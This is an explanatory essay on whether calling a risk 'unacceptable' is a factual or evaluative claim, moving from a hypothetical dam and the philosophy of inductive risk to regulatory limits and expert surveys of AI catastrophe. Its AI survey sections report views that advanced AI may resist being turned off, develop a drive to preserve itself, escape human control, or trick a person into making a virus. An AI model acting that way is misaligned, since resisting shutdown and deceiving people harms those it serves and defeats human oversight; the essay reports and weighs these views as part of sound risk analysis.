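# Is "Unacceptable Risk" a Fact or a Value Judgement? The Question and Its Consequences for AI Risk Communication

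## What is claimed when a risk is called unacceptable

In arguments over artificial intelligence (AI), people on several sides call risks acceptable or unacceptable. Some who want to slow development say that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and that nobody may take such a risk on everyone else's behalf. Some who want faster development answer that the benefits justify the risk. Sceptics doubt that the risk of catastrophe is large enough to be worth arguing over. Speakers often present these judgements as if they were measurements. They may instead be value judgements, which are claims about what is good, bad, permissible or worth its drawbacks, rather than about what is or will be the case. They may also be partly both. The difference affects how an honest speaker should present them and what, if anything, a listener who disagrees has got wrong.

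Engineers, regulators and philosophers faced this problem with reactors, toxic chemicals and dams before it arose with AI. In a hypothetical case, a company owns a dam that engineers estimate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given year. A failure would kill all 500 people who live below it. The owner calls the risk acceptable and the residents call it unacceptable, though neither side disputes the engineers' figure.

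### Risk and probability

In everyday speech, a risk is a situation in which something bad may happen but need not. The technical senses are narrower. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) distinguishes several, three of which matter for the dam. "Risk" can mean the unwanted event itself, as when someone calls a flood one of the risks of living in the valley. It can mean the probability of that event, here 1 in 10,000 a year. It can also mean the expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity. If severity is measured in deaths, the dam's risk in this sense is 500 × 1/10,000, or 0.05 expected deaths a year. Professional risk analysts normally mean the expectation value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this usage entered their field with an influential study of reactor safety in 1975, and some analysts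 now accept no other.

The dam's expected toll of 0.05 deaths a year is the same as that of a bad bend in a road that kills one driver every twenty years. But the dam would kill nobody in almost every year, and then everybody in the valley in a single year. Is someone who minds the dam more than the bend making a mistake?

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry gives a sharper version of the case, comparing a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so a rule of minimising expected deaths requires the second option. Many people would choose the first because they want above all to avoid large disasters. The rule can also conflict with fairness. Exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death produces fewer expected deaths (0.9) than exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01 (1.0), so the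 rule requires putting the one person at risk. The entry treats resistance to both results as morally reasonable. A defender of the rule, using the same numbers, can reply that over many choices like the first, choosing the first option would lead to twice as many deaths on average.

"Probability" is ambiguous as well. Read as a frequency, 1 in 10,000 means that among a very large number of dams like this one, about one in every 10,000 would fail in a year. Some philosophers instead read it as a propensity, a physical tendency in this particular dam. Read as a degree of belief, it expresses how strongly somebody expects a failure, given what they know. Hansson observes that technological risk analysts officially work with frequencies or propensities. That is easy to defend for a mass-produced valve whose failures people have counted for decades, but harder for a single dam, where the figure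 depends on models and judgement. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so a person's p(doom), the informal name for their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is a degree of belief.

An exact figure from experts does not remove the uncertainty for everyone else. Hansson argues that, for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the dominant part of the risk. Suppose the engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 a year. A resident is 99 per cent sure that their analysis is sound, but sees a 1 per cent chance that they missed a flaw that would make the true figure 1 in 100. Her own probability is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, which is roughly 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. This is double the official figure, and half of it comes from a mistake she thinks unlikely. Her disagreement with the owner would then be partly about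 the facts. To set that factual disagreement aside, assume that she and her neighbours accept the same figure as the owner, 1 in 10,000.

### The estimate, the limit and the verdict

How can they agree on that and still disagree? The residents' reasoning, written out, runs like this:

1. The dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 500 people.
2. Nobody may impose more than a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of such a disaster.
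3. So the risk from the dam is unacceptable.

The first line is a risk estimate, a statement of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The second sets a risk limit, the highest level of risk that someone judges may be imposed or borne. Policy texts also use the terms risk threshold, risk tolerance and acceptance criterion. The conclusion is the verdict, which people reach by comparing the estimate with the limit. The owner reasons the same way from the same estimate but uses a limit of 1 in 1,000, and so reaches the opposite verdict. Neither has made a logical error, and a closer inspection of the concrete won't settle the disagreement if it only confirms the estimate.

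The estimate still matters. If the engineers revised it to 1 in 200,000, the residents would have to accept the dam by their own standard, and if they revised it to 1 in 500, the owner would have to reject it. When the estimate falls outside the range between the two limits, the parties agree on whether the risk is acceptable, even though they disagree about the limit. Better evidence can therefore end a dispute about acceptability, even one that began as a dispute about values, if it moves the estimate far enough.

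A limit need not be a number. The owner may instead be weighing the danger against the electricity the dam generates and the cost of strengthening it. *Risk and uncertainty*, Oxford University Press' summary of a textbook chapter on engineering ethics, contrasts this risk–benefit approach with a version of the precautionary principle under which probability doesn't matter, only whether a sufficiently bad outcome could occur if nobody takes precautions. Someone who reasons that way needs to estimate only whether such an outcome is possible, so their judgement depends almost entirely on the limit, which here is how bad an outcome must be to count.

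The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry distinguishes pessimism from caution. A pessimist assigns bad outcomes a higher probability than the most plausible one, while a cautious person may have ordinary beliefs but chooses so as to keep the worst outcomes improbable, even if this lowers the expected benefit. The word "alarmist", which the owner may want to use for the residents, confuses the two traits. The residents are cautious, and correcting their beliefs would be pointless because the owner shares them.

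The same goes for AI. One person may call the risk of catastrophe unacceptable because she thinks catastrophe is likely, another because he thinks even a 0.1 per cent chance is too much to impose on the world. A sceptic who puts the chance near zero and an enthusiast who puts it at 5 per cent but expects enormous benefits may both call the risk acceptable. An argument about probabilities might change the sceptic's mind without changing the enthusiast's.

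### Who may set the limit

The residents could also object that even if 1 in 1,000 were a sensible limit, it was not the owner's place to choose it. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson objects that the expectation value treats risks as impersonal and ignores how risks and benefits fall on different people. Most of us care whether someone makes a fortune by endangering themselves or by endangering somebody else, and two risks of the same size need not be equally acceptable. If the owner were the only person living in the valley below the dam, her judgement about what risk to accept would carry far more weight.

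Giving every resident a veto would be unworkable. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry points out that if imposing a risk required the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, any citizen could forbid all the others to drive through town, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". Yet it is hard to say which risks are small enough to impose without consent. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of a rights-violating harm itself violates a right, and he found no credible cut-off in a tradition that counts the theft of a penny as a violation. The entry suggests granting each person a right against exposure to risk, but one that other considerations can override. They may do so when the exposure is part of a fair system of exchange that works to that person's advantage, as when you may drive near me because I may drive near you. On this test, much would depend on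 whether the residents get cheap power, compensation or a share in the decision. The figure of 0.05 deaths a year includes none of this information, and two people who had all of it could still disagree about what is fair.

### Three contrasts that people run together

Many people would mix up three contrasts if asked whether the residents' verdict is a fact. They would say that it is "subjective" or "just an opinion", or that "experts disagree". A claim is descriptive if it is about how things are, and evaluative if it is about how good, bad or permissible they are. It is objective if it is true or false independently of what any particular person or group thinks or prefers, and subjective otherwise. It is settled if informed people no longer dispute it. A few claims about the dam show that these contrasts can combine in different ways.

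| Claim | Descriptive or evaluative | Objective or subjective | Settled or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hundred people live below the dam | Descriptive | Objective | Settled |
| All the spillway gates could jam in one flood | Descriptive | Objective | Disputed among engineers |
| The dam frightens the residents | Descriptive | Subjective | Settled |
| Flooding the valley for amusement would be wrong | Evaluative | Philosophers disagree | Settled |
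| The risk from the dam is unacceptable | Evaluative | Philosophers disagree | Disputed |

Engineers can argue for years about the gates even though the question has a factual answer, so disagreement is poor evidence that a question is about values. Agreement that it would be wrong to drown a village for fun is likewise no sign that "wrong" describes something an instrument could detect. "Evaluative" also does not simply mean "subjective", because philosophers have long disputed whether value judgements can be objectively true. Hansson regards risk itself as both factual and evaluative.

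The vocabulary of risk research adds to the confusion. Researchers use "objective risk" for a frequency. "Subjective risk" once meant a person's guess at that frequency, but according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, it often came to mean the person's overall sense of how serious a danger is, including whether they have any control over it. The entry also calls the usual label for this, "risk perception", misleading, because researchers use it for attitudes and expectations, which are not perceptions. If a survey finds that the residents' subjective risk exceeds the objective risk, the residents may have the probability wrong, or they may have it right and mind the danger more than the surveyor does.

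"Unacceptable" can also mean "over the limit in the rules". If the regulator's limit is 1 in 100,000, the dam's risk exceeds it, and a clerk can check that without making a value judgement. The claim that an AI practice falls into the European Union's legal category of unacceptable risk can be checked against the rules in the same way. Someone who adds that the rule is right, or too lax, is making a value judgement again.

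### Where the division of labour came from

A natural proposal is that scientists should estimate the risk and voters or their representatives should set the limit. Three American works of the 1970s and 1980s shaped this idea, though not all of their writers thought the two tasks were easy to separate.

The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg argued in *Science and trans-science* (1972) that many public issues depend on questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science", which he called trans-scientific. He therefore thought it too simple to say that scientists establish whether supersonic airliners will cause skin cancer and politicians decide whether to build them. One of his examples was the genetic effect of low doses of radiation. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, and confirming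 this directly at the 95 per cent confidence level would take about eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a very rare disaster, such as a reactor accident or an earthquake that destroys Hoover Dam. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of a reactor's components and get a figure of, say, one accident in ten million per reactor per year. But they cannot prove that they have thought of every way the reactor could fail, and it is impractical to test the figure by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

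These are questions of fact, since the mice either would or would not mutate. Weinberg also listed some value questions, such as which branches of science deserve priority, but he noted that science cannot settle these for a different reason, which is that they concern what is valuable rather than what is true. So "science cannot tell us" may mean that the experiment is too big, or that no experiment is relevant. A correspondent in the journal *Minerva*, replying under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. This is a good objection, because the dam's failure rate may become better known as engineers learn more about old concrete, whereas no advance in measurement will by itself settle how much danger the owner is entitled to impose.

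Weinberg thought a scientist's first duty in such debates was to make clear where science ends, and that the public had a right to be heard on questions beyond that point. He admitted that public discussion makes remote accidents seem more plausible than the specialists intended. But he also thought public debate was partly responsible for the added emphasis on safety in American reactors, at a time when Soviet engineers had only recently begun to put containment shells around theirs.

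William Lowrance's *Of acceptable risk* (1976) distinguishes more firmly between measuring risk and judging safety. It treats measuring a risk as scientific work. Judging whether something is safe means judging whether its risks are acceptable, which it treats as a matter of values and politics. Scientists could welcome this distinction because it left the measurement to them. Harold Davis (1976), recommending the book in *Physics Today*, wrote that only people with technical training can estimate such risks definitively, and he expected them to do so with their customary objectivity.

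The division became official doctrine through *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by a US National Research Council committee that Congress had asked to examine how federal agencies assess cancer risks from chemicals. The report distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessors establish whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and the overall risk that results. Managers weigh that risk against costs and other concerns and choose what to do, which in the committee's view necessarily takes value judgements about "the acceptability of risk". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says it has built the report's principles into its practice ever since.

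The committee told agencies to keep the two activities clearly distinct in thought but declined to put them in separate organisations. It reasoned that moving the assessors elsewhere would not improve the underlying knowledge and would disrupt communication that both sides need. In the chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, it also conceded that the assessment itself involves policy choices. One of its examples concerns a nitrosamine, a chemical that causes cancer in rats. Analysts had used three mathematical models to estimate the dose that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. Two gave 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, and the third gave 2.7, up to ninety times as much. Such models can fit the experimental data about equally well, so it is often impossible to choose among them from the data alone. The committee thought biological plausibility helps, but an assessor may also pick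 a model for how cautious its results are, and so make part of the regulator's choice.

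## Where value judgements enter the estimate of a risk

The analysts who disagreed about the nitrosamine had to choose among models because they had too little data. Philosophers of science have an older argument that more data would not remove the need for value judgements, because somebody still has to decide when there is enough. That argument applies even if more rat studies would have settled the choice of model, as a believer in the division of labour might say.

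### Rudner's argument

The American philosopher Richard Rudner made the case in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), in roughly these steps:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
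5. Judging how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner pointed out that we should want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

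A little algebra makes the fourth step exact. Suppose an engineer must either declare the dam's spillway gates safe or withhold the declaration, and that her probability that they are safe is p. Let C1 be the cost of wrongly declaring them safe, and C2 the cost of wrongly withholding, which might be a drained reservoir and a winter of needless repairs. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and withholding has an expected cost of p × C2. Declaring is therefore the better choice only if

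p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the engineer needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that the gates are safe before declaring them so. If a false "safe" is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she needs to be 90 per cent sure, and if it is 99 times as bad, 99 per cent. An engineer who is 95 per cent sure should therefore declare the gates safe at a ratio of 9 to 1 but not at 99 to 1, even though the evidence is the same.

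The rule assumes that correct decisions cause no losses and that the losses from both mistakes can be measured on one scale. People who want faster AI development can use it as readily as people who want caution, since C2 includes whatever the public loses by waiting, such as the benefits of earlier cures. If someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, the rule can never be satisfied, because the required confidence rises to 100 per cent, which by Rudner's second step nobody ever reaches.

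### Can scientists just report the probability?

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, rejected the first step. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) he argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but should assign them probabilities and leave the decisions to whoever has to act. One of his examples was a batch of polio vaccine that may or may not contain live virus. How sure we need to be that it is clean depends on whether we mean to inject children or animals. The scientist testing the batch may not know which, so she has no single value to use for how bad an error would be. On this view the engineer should report only the probability, 95 per cent, and the owner and residents can put in their own values for C1 and C2.

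Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that to report a probability of 95 per cent is to accept another hypothesis, that the evidence supports 95 per cent. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. This seems right about belief, since a person can be 95 per cent confident of something without having decided anything. It is less convincing about a published figure, because the engineer has to stop inspecting, choose a model and decide what counts as a failure before she can report one.

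Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) focuses on those earlier choices. Its main example is research on whether dioxins, a family of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Over more than a decade, three sets of pathologists examined slides of the same rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Some tissue is hard to classify. Calling a doubtful growth malignant makes regulators more likely to restrict a chemical that is harmless at the doses in question, while calling it benign makes them more likely to permit a harmful one. Any probability calculated from the counts depends on those judgements. Choosing a significance level, the statistical cut-off for treating a result as more than chance, involves a similar trade-off, because with a given number of rats, a stricter cut-off means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers.

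In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas distinguished two roles for values in science. A pathologist who calls a growth benign because her employer sells the chemical is using a value directly, as if it were evidence, and Douglas rules this out. She uses a value indirectly when she considers what a mistake would do to people in deciding how sure she ought to be before calling the growth benign. Douglas thinks she can't avoid this and should be open about it.

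In *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), the German philosopher Gregor Betz argues that scientists can also avoid these value judgements by hedging. They can give ranges, state what follows if a certain assumption holds, or list what they cannot exclude, until their claims are as secure as the everyday facts that nobody needs a value judgement to accept. The pathologists could have reported a third category of doubtful growths, and the nitrosamine analysts could have given the whole range of their models' results without anyone having to pick one.

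Betz seems right that a careful report need not favour anybody's values. But a regulator who has to write a single number into a rule can do little with a ninety-fold range. If she asks the scientists to narrow it further than the data allow, their choice of how to do so will be the kind Douglas describes.

Engineers make the same kind of choice when they calculate the chance of an accident that nobody has yet seen. Suppose a disaster requires two safety valves to fail in the same year, and each fails with a probability of 1 in 500. Multiplying gives 1 in 250,000. But as *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out, this is correct only if the failures are independent, and bad maintenance or extreme heat could disable both valves. If one failure in ten had a cause that also disabled the other valve, the probability would be at least 1 in 5,000, fifty times as high. The degree of dependence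 is a fact about the valves, but when nobody has measured it, the assessor has to make an assumption. How cautious she makes it depends partly on which error she would rather risk.

### Deaths per ton or deaths per miner

Values can also enter before there is any uncertainty. Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson gave the standard example in *Risk/Benefit Analysis* (1982), and the psychologist Paul Slovic emphasized it in *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science* (1999). Whether American coal mining became safer between 1950 and 1970 depends on the measure, because accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell substantially while deaths per thousand miners rose somewhat.

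Coal mining can become safer per ton of coal while becoming more dangerous for each miner. In an invented example, 1,000 miners dig a million tons of coal in one year and two of them die. Later, with better machines, 400 miners dig two million tons in a year and one of them dies. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 2 to 0.5, but deaths per thousand miners have risen from 2 to 2.5.

Crouch and Wilson thought that deaths per ton suited someone who takes the nation's need for coal as given, and deaths per miner suited a union leader. Both rates are facts, and more accurate counts won't show that one of them is the real risk. Slovic listed several other measures of the risk of death, including loss of life expectancy, which counts a young person's death as worse than an old person's. A plain count of deaths treats them equally, which is also a value judgement. An assessor can avoid choosing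 one measure by publishing several, but headlines usually include only one.

### Asking experts about AI catastrophe

A person's p(doom) is a degree of belief, so researchers have to ask people for it. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* warns that people tend to be overconfident in their own probability estimates, and experts may be as well.

The longest-running series of AI researcher surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey, which asked respondents to enter a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2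 per cent.

AI Impacts published its newest results in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same question was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. The group warns that the sample does not represent the whole field and probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

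The answers vary widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that, in what appears to be the same survey, a quarter of respondents put the probability at 1 per cent or less and a quarter at 25 per cent or more. In a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80 per cent, while others thought the evidence for catastrophe very weak. Some declined to answer because they thought too little was known. Jeffrey's proposal leaves them out because they have no probability to report, whereas Betz's can include them because "we do not know enough to say" can be a well-supported finding.

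The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts alongside "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In its May and June 2026 survey for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. It asked for separate forecasts for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which, by 2030, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

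| Who answered | Event | Date or condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, rapid progress | 10% |
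| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |

The two 10 per cent figures in the table are estimates of different outcomes, so their match does not show agreement. The AI Impacts wording includes a future in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses control over its affairs. The institute's definition excludes that future but includes a disaster that kills a billion people and from which the rest recover. The institute's figure is also conditional on rapid progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25 per cent chance and slow progress 75 per cent would combine the institute's medians for the two scenarios into 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 per cent. Someone who gives rapid progress a 75 per cent chance would get 8 per cent.

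### How much the question matters

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving each respondent one of three versions of a question. One covered extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, one only cases where humans fail to control advanced AI, and one the next hundred years. The median estimate was 5 per cent for AI advances in general and 10 per cent for loss of control. The second outcome is included in the first and so can't be more likely, but no individual need have been inconsistent, because different people answered each version. The share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent was 47 per cent for AI advances in general and 51 per cent for loss of control. Because respondents favour round numbers, this small difference was enough to move the median from 5 to 10.

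The same caution applies to the apparent doubling of concern, from 5 to 10 per cent, between 2023 and 2024. Concern did rise, but by much less than that. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of the 2024 respondents gave an estimate of at least 10 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent when the 2023 answers are pooled in the same way.

Other changes of wording matter more. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was then 9 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for the direct question. People may assign less probability to the worst outcome when they must also consider four others. Forecasts of dates vary even more. In the same survey, the median year for an even chance that machines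 could do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2047, while for the full automation of all occupations it was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as one reason to treat expert surveys with care.

An added assumption can change the question too. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the AI Impacts question to people attending a talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. They told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and the median answer before the talk was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. That is several times the researchers' figure, but the audience had chosen to come and picked from bands rather than typing a number, so the comparison doesn't show how much the assumption contributed.

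Two panels can seem to disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe because they define the word differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, and for 18 of them put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 above 10 per cent if business continues as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent with slow progress and 1 per cent with rapid progress. But the 272 experts' examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, while the institute's definition requires the deaths of 10 per cent of humanity, which is over 800 million people. The institute classes a $100 billion loss as a "major harm event", which its experts think more likely than not by 2050. Where to set the threshold for "catastrophe" is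 a choice, and a speaker who quotes the percentage without the definition makes that choice for the listener.

### Why the experts disagree

Some people put the risk at 1 per cent and others at 25 per cent when answering the same question, so wording can't explain the difference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, whose beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, that future systems will have no goals of their own, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw future AI as an agent that may be hard to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

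The people least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining such concepts would improve the debate. But people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on the subject. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. The survey had a response rate of 10 per cent and found only correlations, so it can't settle who is right.

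It helps to separate the kinds of disagreement. "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" is a claim about what will happen. "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42 per cent accepted, combines a forecast about artificial general intelligence (here, AI that outdoes the best human scientists) with a judgement about what deserves attention.

Researchers also disagree about what to do. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, 34 per cent of researchers said they would be most optimistic with faster AI progress over the next five years, 34 per cent with slower progress and 29 per cent with the current pace. Yet half of all those surveyed put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more.

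### What evidence can still correct

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects that predictions of extinction are not scientific. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. A 10 per cent forecast of extinction is indeed hard to refute. If extinction does not happen, the forecaster can say that the more likely outcome occurred, and if it does, there may be nobody left to check the forecast.

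But such a forecast usually depends on claims that people can test. In one scenario in the same article, an AI tricks somebody into making a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replies that a pathogen does not assemble itself, and that an error in the sequence, temperature or order of steps would probably ruin it. Laboratory evidence bears on that argument. Experiments can also test whether AI systems resist being turned off. If a forecaster learns that a step in her scenario is much harder than she thought but keeps the same overall estimate, she should explain why.

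Forecasters can also build a record on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If forecasters are well calibrated, then over many such questions, about half of the events they give a 50 per cent chance should happen. A good record would be some reason to trust the same people's forecasts about extinction, but not a strong one, because the skills may not carry over.

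Once someone has fixed the event, the measure, the period and the conditions, her estimate can be wrong whatever anyone's values are. Those four choices are partly up to her, as is how much evidence to require before she commits herself to an estimate. The question of how much evidence to require may arise even when deciding whether to investigate. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert all the ordinary water on Earth and end life here. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* recalls that researchers soon showed there was no such substance. If they had heeded the warning and not tried to make polywater, we might still not know that it doesn't exist.

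## How the limit on acceptable risk is set, with worked figures for AI

The owner of the dam used a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year and the residents used 1 in 100,000, but neither explained how they chose their number. Regulators, economists and philosophers have proposed several ways of setting a limit. Each combines facts with at least one value judgement, and the results for AI differ greatly. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as air travel may be asking for a chance of extinction below 1 in 50 million a year. On another calculation, people alive today would gain life expectancy from a gamble with a 96 per cent chance of killing everybody.

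### Inferring the limit from behaviour

The American engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that people's behaviour shows what risks they accept. He assumed that a society finds, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its established technologies. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure to activities such as driving, flying, hunting and using electricity, and compared them with the money people spent on each activity or gained from it. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk when they had chosen the activity as when they had not. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

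Starr thought people judged the risks they chose against the risk of dying from disease, which is about one in a million per hour, or a little under 1 per cent a year. A thousandth of that is about 1 in 100,000 a year, the same as the residents' limit for the dam. Most people would not have chosen the risk of an AI catastrophe either, so a follower of Starr might start from the same figure and raise it if the benefits were large.

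The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues tested Starr's assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members thought most of the current risks were too high, so they evidently did not think that living with a risk meant accepting it. They thought, as Starr had inferred of the public, that more beneficial activities could be riskier, but familiarity and control mattered to them as well as whether people chose the risk. A sample of 76 people from one organisation can't establish a national limit, but it does show that the risks people run and the risks they find acceptable can differ.

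*Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff et al., 1981) raises a more basic objection, that people accept options rather than risks. A resident may stay below the dam because she can't sell her house. If an engineer then finds a cheap repair that would make a failure ten times less likely, she can reasonably call the old risk unacceptable, although neither the risk nor her values have changed.

Inferring acceptable risk from people's behaviour works especially badly for AI. Somebody who uses a chatbot every day shows that she finds it useful, but not that she accepts a chance of catastrophe, because giving up the chatbot would barely reduce that chance.

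### Fixed limits

A regulator can instead publish numerical limits. The UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangers at work, set out three in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), each expressed as one person's yearly chance of death. The Executive would normally call a risk unacceptable, whatever the benefits, if it is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom somebody else imposes it. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, people may run the risk for the benefits if its managers have made it "as low as reasonably practicable".

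British courts interpret that phrase through a 1949 case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If strengthening the dam's spillway would halve the chance of failure, it would save 0.025 expected lives a year, or one over forty years. If the regulator valued preventing a death at £2 million, and treated a cost of more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the owner would have to pay up to £6 million. The duty partly answers Fischhoff's objection, because it makes whether a risk is acceptable depend on what else the owner could do. But someone has to choose the £2 million and the factor of three, and there is no agreed figure for the factor.

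The Executive's limits draw on Starr's method to some extent, since it based the limit for workers partly on the risk that people in the most dangerous ordinary jobs already faced. However, it allows workers only ten times the risk it allows the public, whereas Starr allowed a thousand times as much risk when people chose it.

The dam gives each resident a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, which is exactly the limit for the public. That limit takes no account of 500 people dying together. The Executive proposed a separate limit for large accidents, which makes an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The dam meets that limit too. But if the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 50,000 a year for an accident that kills 500, and the dam would not meet it.

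The Executive did not write these limits for human extinction, and when applied to it they differ by a factor of 80 million. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. The limit for one member of the public would therefore permit a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction a year, which adds up to about 1 per cent over a century. The proportional rule for large accidents would permit a chance of 1 in 800 billion a year for eight billion deaths, a figure that no test could confirm.

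Even under the more lenient limit, whether the risk from AI is acceptable depends on the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 2 per cent chance, if progress is slow, that by 2100 AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 3,700 a year. If exactly a tenth of humanity died, each person's annual risk would be 1 in 37,000, which is below the limit. For rapid progress the experts gave 10 per cent, and the same calculation puts each person's risk at about 1 in 7,000, which is above the limit. Some proposals for AI policy include numerical limits of this kind, and anyone setting one has to decide whether to apply it to each person's risk or to the size of the disaster.

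### As safe as flying

Another way to set a numerical limit is to ask the public which industry's safety AI should match. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) asked 933 Australians this in 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying carries a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight and kills about 150 people a year. According to the article, AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as flying by expert forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times as risky by AI experts' estimates.

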